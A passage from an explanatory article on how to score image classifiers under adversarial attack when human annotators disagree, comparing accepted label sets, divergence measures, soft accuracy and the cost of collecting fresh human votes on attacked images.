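f(x′) is not in A(x′)

If the set contains every class with at least 25 percent of the votes, it consists of "cat" and "dog" both before and after the attack on the lawn photograph. The attack therefore fails. To succeed, the attacker would have to make the classifier give an answer outside the set, such as "frog" or "truck".

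The result depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 40 percent, only "cat" qualifies under the old votes, but both classes qualify under the new ones. The rule also gives a class with a quarter of the votes as much credit as one with three quarters.

Accepted label sets work best for pictures with several objects, but single-choice votes are a poor way to build them. If people divide evenly among five objects on a desk, each object gets 20 percent of the votes, and a 25 percent cutoff excludes them all. ReaL accuracy avoids this problem because its reviewers judged each proposed class separately.

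A classifier can also switch between accepted answers without penalty. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) therefore sets two requirements for a classifier when an image changes in ways people tolerate: it must stay correct, and it must keep the same prediction. Checking the second requirement revealed weaknesses that did not show up in accuracy on altered images. With the 25 percent threshold, the classifier meets the first requirement on the lawn photograph but not the second.

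A classifier can also return a set of classes. In conformal prediction, this set contains the right class with a probability chosen in advance. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) adapts the method to cases where annotators disagree. To defeat such a classifier, an attacker would have to push every acceptable class out of the set or make the set too large to be useful.

### Compare the classifier's probabilities with the votes

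The simplest measure based on vote shares is expected agreement, the chance that a randomly chosen person gives the classifier's answer:

expected agreement = p′( f(x′) )

Other measures use all the probabilities. One is cross-entropy, the loss used in training, with the votes p′ as the target. Two more are

KL divergence = Σ p′(k) log [ p′(k) / q′(k) ]

total variation distance = ½ Σ | p′(k) − q′(k) |

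Jensen-Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint. Using the old votes means replacing p′ with p. The table shows the results for the attacked lawn photograph. Jensen-Shannon divergence uses base-2 logarithms, so it runs from 0 to 1; all other logarithms are natural.

| Measure | Better if | With the old votes | With the new votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
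| Expected agreement for "dog" | higher | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Cross-entropy | lower | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| KL divergence | lower | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Total variation distance | lower | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | lower | 0.09 | 0.04 |

The classifier looks better with the new votes on every measure, because the attack moved people toward "dog" too.

An attacker can lower expected agreement just by making people disagree about the image. The answer "cat" scored 0.59 before the attack, but no answer can score more than 0.47 after it. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same limit applies to experts. Five radiologists labeled 500 chest X-rays, and three others were tested against those labels. The three matched the majority label 95 percent of the time when all five had agreed, but only 63 percent of the time when the five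 had split three to two.

Subtracting the classifier's expected agreement from the highest possible expected agreement corrects for this. The resulting shortfall for "dog" is 0.24 with the old votes and zero with the new ones. To succeed on this measure, an attacker has to make the classifier choose a label that got fewer votes than another.

Cross-entropy has the same weakness. Li and Michael (2022), in *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data*, point out that even if a model matched human opinion perfectly, an attacker could raise its cross-entropy by finding inputs that divide people. They suggest subtracting the entropy of the votes, which leaves the KL divergence. For the attacked lawn photograph, human disagreement accounts for 0.88 of the cross-entropy of 1.00, and the classifier's own error accounts for the remaining 0.12.

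Both measures are sensitive to stray votes. If one person in 51 clicks "ship" by accident and the classifier gives "ship" a probability of one in a million, that click adds 0.27 to the cross-entropy but changes the total variation distance by at most 0.02.

On any measure that uses the full set of probabilities, a classifier can also get a worse score for resisting the attack. Suppose another classifier still gives "cat" a probability of 0.98 and the other two classes 0.01 each. Its total variation distance from the new votes is 0.51, more than twice that of the classifier that switched to "dog". Confident classifiers would score badly even without an attack.

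Developers could improve such a score by making the probabilities less extreme after training, without changing any answers. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) studies these adjustments on skin images and scores the results against distributions of simulated expert opinions. Calibration makes probabilities more informative, but it does not necessarily make an answer harder to change.

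These measures reveal differences that accuracy does not show. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, networks trained on gold labels and networks trained on vote shares were about equally accurate, but their KL divergence from the human votes was 0.60 with gold labels and 0.41 with vote shares. All the test images were unmodified.

Peterson and colleagues also used second-best accuracy, which checks whether a network's second choice matches people's second choice. Training on vote shares improved this accuracy by about 5 percent on average. But the measure is undefined for the lawn photograph under the new votes, because the top two classes are tied.

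### Which comparison people prefer

*Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) compares scoring measures on six text datasets. Five cover hate speech, offensive language, misogyny in Arabic, moral sentiment and whether one sentence follows from another. The sixth contains descriptions of legal problems, each of which practicing lawyers assigned to one or more of 33 categories.

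The researchers propose soft accuracy, which adds up the overlap between the votes and the predictions:

soft accuracy = Σ min( p(k), q(k) )

Soft accuracy is one minus the total variation distance, so the attacked lawn photograph scores 0.77 with the new votes. In simulations, soft accuracy had a correlation above 0.9 with a score based on Jensen-Shannon divergence. Its correlation with ordinary accuracy was much weaker.

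To see which measure matches human preferences, the researchers showed lawyers the human distribution and a model's prediction for the same legal problem, without saying which was which. The lawyers chose the more accurate one, both, or neither. The researchers then correlated each measure's scores for 25 combinations of language model and training method with how often lawyers chose the model's prediction.

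The correlation was 0.69 for the score based on Jensen-Shannon divergence, 0.61 for soft micro F1 (a version of soft accuracy for texts with several labels) and 0.44 for ordinary micro F1. Jensen-Shannon divergence therefore had a slightly higher correlation than soft micro F1, although the paper's abstract says the new soft measure had the best. With only 25 combinations, the difference between 0.69 and 0.61 may be due to chance.

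Kurniawan and colleagues recommend reporting both, but prefer the soft measure for a single, easily understood number. Jensen-Shannon scores tend to bunch near the top of their scale. The attacked lawn photograph would score 0.96 out of a perfect 1, even though the attack changed the classifier's answer.

The study included no images or attacks, and its test of human preferences used only the legal texts. It supports using these measures for disputed labels in general, but it can't show which one best separates a harmful attack from a harmless one.

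### Compare the classifier's change with people's change

A classifier that starts out overconfident will be far from the votes whether or not anyone attacks it. Measuring change avoids this problem. One simple version uses total variation distance (TV):

excess change = TV(q, q′) − TV(p, p′)

In the example, the classifier's probabilities moved by 0.55 and the votes by 0.12, which leaves an excess of 0.43. To score well, an attack has to move the classifier much further than it moves people. An image that was ambiguous from the start is scored the same way as any other, and an attack scores lower if it also changes what people see.

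The formula makes a classifier that always answers "frog" look perfectly stable, so the score should be reported with an accuracy measure. The formula also cannot distinguish random differences between panels of 51 people from changes in perception, so a shift as small as 0.12 means little on a single image.

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, developed a fuller version for ordinary distortions such as blur, noise and frost. They plotted the accuracy of people and of each network as the images got worse, then compared the areas under the curves:

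human-relative robustness = 1 − (area by which people lead) / (area under people's curve)

A network scores 1 if it is at least as accurate as people at every level of distortion. A second score measures how much more accurate the network is than people at the levels where it does better.

The data came from 7,718 participants, who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 classes. No network matched people across the whole range, though a few did slightly better at particular levels.

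Shen and colleagues chose to study average performance under distortion rather than attacks designed to find the worst case. Once people have labeled a set of blurred pictures, researchers can reuse those labels for every network, but for attacks they would have to measure the human curve again each time.

Researchers can also compare how strong a perturbation must be to change people's answers as often as a network's, instead of scoring both at one fixed perturbation budget. Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations typically had to be about twice as strong to disrupt people as much as the kind of robust network used to design them.

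### Why votes on the clean image are not enough

Suppose two other attacks on the lawn photograph also make the classifier answer "dog". The first doesn't affect people, who still divide 30, 18 and 3, with 18 saying "dog". The second makes the animal look so much like a dog that 45 people say "dog", 3 say "cat" and 3 say "frog". The votes on the original photograph give "dog" an expected agreement of 0.35 in both cases, but the actual agreement is 0.35 for the first attack and 0.88 for the second.

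Scoring against votes on the original image can't distinguish these attacks. It also gives a classifier credit for answering "cat" in the second case, although hardly anyone still sees a cat. More votes on the original would only give a more precise estimate of how people labeled the image before the attack.

Votes on clean images remain useful for attacks that don't change how people perceive the images. Researchers can check whether an attack meets this condition by collecting new votes on a random sample of attacked images. If the votes shift on average by no more than the usual difference between two panels, the old votes are probably good enough for that attack, network and perturbation budget.

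### Do votes measure truth or opinion?

All of these rules assume that human judgments are a suitable standard. One objection is that a vote measures opinion, while a photograph usually has a true label regardless of what people see in it.

Stutz and colleagues distinguish disagreement due to missing information from disagreement due to annotators' mistakes. Better training and more annotators can reduce only the mistakes, and the votes alone are often not enough to tell which caused a disagreement.

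For some labels, there is no fact independent of human judgment. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that the accepted answers in medical imaging are partly social products, using the classification of bone marrow cells as its example. So 94 percent accuracy against such labels does not mean that the system matches clinical reality 94 percent of the time.

Li and Michael assume that all annotators have the same probability of choosing each label and that a model should reproduce those probabilities. They acknowledge that this is a simplification. In some tasks, the right response to disagreement is to clarify the instructions until people agree. Their approach suits questions such as "What would people call this?" better than "Which species is this?"

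How to score a classifier on an attacked photograph depends on its task. The gold label remains relevant if the classifier has to identify the real animal, even when people can no longer recognize it, but new human votes on the attacked photograph are the better standard if it has to describe the picture as people see it.

### Does dropping disputed images hide real failures?

The argument for dropping disputed images, that nobody can clearly call the classifier's answer wrong, fails if the classifier gives an answer that nobody supports. If it had called the lawn photograph a truck, an 80 percent agreement rule would still have dropped the image, even though all 51 people rejected "truck". An accepted label set would have counted that answer as an error.

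Li and Michael raised a similar concern about language data. Annotators wrote pairs of sentences to fool a model that judges whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The dataset includes a pair only if several other people agreed on its label. Searching for examples on which a person and a model disagree tends to produce ambiguous ones. Filtering for agreement may then remove too many of these, including some on which the model was confidently wrong.

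Li and Michael couldn't examine the discarded pairs, so they looked for an effect on training. They trained one model on about 943,000 ordinary pairs, one on about 163,000 adversarial pairs, and one on both. They tested all three on 3,113 ordinary pairs, each with 100 human judgments.

The three models had similar accuracy, but the one trained only on adversarial data was much more overconfident, especially on ambiguous pairs. Its probabilities were also further from the human votes. Adding the ordinary data to the training set removed most of the problem.

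The filter may have caused this overconfidence, but the study doesn't prove it. The adversarial collection was smaller, and its texts differed from the test pairs. Its writers may also have preferred clear examples from the start, because those were the surest way to expose a mistake. The experiment concerns training on filtered data, so it can't show how many failures a filtered image benchmark would miss.

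Reporting results separately for each level of agreement is a compromise. Elangovan and colleagues found that it exposed weaknesses that an overall average can hide. In detecting medical devices on the X-rays, the radiologists had an F1 score of 0.98 when the labels were unanimous and 0.72 when they were most divided. (F1 penalizes both missed findings and false alarms, and its maximum is 1.) Four AI models stayed near 0.76 at every level of agreement. They appeared slightly better than the radiologists on the most disputed cases, but two, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1, trailed by more than 0.20 on unanimous ones.

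That result supports giving clear images more weight when ranking classifiers, but it doesn't justify leaving out the disputed ones. A robustness benchmark could report results for both groups, along with how often the classifier gave a label that no human chose.

Filters can also accidentally change a test's difficulty. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) started with 318 cases that three dermatologists had considered good enough to assess. Because of how the public data was formatted, each doctor's separate diagnoses could be recovered for only 78 of them. These 78 cases had more diagnoses and lower average confidence than the 240 that dropped out, which made the test more ambiguous.

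### What new votes would cost

The CIFAR-10H votes cost about $3,900, or 39 cents per image, before any platform fees. Researchers can reuse the votes to test any number of networks on clean images.

Attacked images need new human votes for each network. At the same rate, labeling a complete attacked test set for each of 100 networks would cost about $390,000 in total. Labeling only the 2,629 failures of the record CIFAR-10 network would cost about $1,000, but it would miss images where the network received credit for an outdated label.

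A random sample is cheaper and covers both kinds of error. Collecting 51 votes on each of 500 attacked images would cost about $200 per network. The estimated share of images with a doubtful label would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points or less. That is precise enough to correct an overall score, though not to decide every image in a benchmark.

Fazlija and colleagues estimate that their procedure, which does not collect class labels, costs about £215 ($293) per attack. Having GPT-4o rate up to 2,966 images instead would cost about $5, but its ratings are less reliable.

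Simulated votes are even cheaper. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* simulates nine dermatologist opinions per image by sampling from a table of how often doctors confuse each pair of conditions. The vote probabilities depend only on the image's class, so if researchers used this method on attacked images, every picture of a cat would get the same expected votes, however much the attack had changed it.

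### Whose judgments should count?

A majority of ordinary viewers may be wrong about a class that takes expertise to recognize, as the mislabeled ferrets in ImageNet show. *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation* (2013) warns that methods for combining annotations can discard the only accurate annotator as an outlier. It also found that trends in algorithm performance depended on how the annotations were combined.

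*A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022) describes several ways to handle disagreement between experts who outline skin lesions. Some researchers use only the most experienced expert's outline, while others average the scores against every expert's outline. Others combine the outlines by majority vote, or by keeping either every area that at least one expert marked or only the areas that all of them marked. For the lawn photograph, accepting every class that anyone chose would allow "cat", "dog" and "frog", while accepting only unanimous choices would allow none.

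A statistical model can instead estimate how strict, lenient or reliable each annotator is and how ambiguous each item is, as in *STABLEVAL* (2026). Stutz and colleagues use a single reliability setting for all annotators and show how the results change as they vary it. But if a method infers reliability mainly from agreement with other annotators, a lone expert can still look unreliable.

Medical specialists also disagree about labels. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) cites a study of 60 melanoma cases at three Spanish hospitals in which agreement between observers was about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

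For everyday objects, the best judges are probably people similar to those who will rely on the classifier. Online panels only approximate this group. The participants in the study by Fazlija and colleagues had a median age of 29, and South Africans were overrepresented. Such a panel may recognize cats well but be worse at judging objects that are familiar only in certain places.

Brown and colleagues planned to publish every judge's answers under an anonymous identifier. Other researchers could then recalculate the results with a different threshold or without particular judges, which they couldn't do if only the majority label were published.

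### Which rules researchers have used on attacked images

The gold label remains the standard for scoring robustness, sometimes with a human check like the one on ImageNette. The cleaned CIFAR-10 benchmark went further by removing individual attacked images whose labels its judges rejected. Stock and Cisse came closest to using a set of accepted labels, by counting a prediction as correct if four of five workers found it relevant.

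Gaziv and colleagues collected new class labels from people at different perturbation strengths and compared the disruption in people with that in networks. Of these studies, theirs comes closest to measuring how much the classifier's responses change relative to people's. Fazlija and colleagues included the most popular human label in their definition of a successful attack but did not test that condition.

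Brown and colleagues published the bird-or-bicycle agreement rule as a proposal, and their planned warm-up used fixed attacks instead of open submissions. Recent work on uncertain labels has mostly been about medicine and text. Researchers have tested expected agreement, uncertainty-adjusted accuracy and the divergence measures on unmodified data, but nobody seems to have used them to score attacked images against new human votes.
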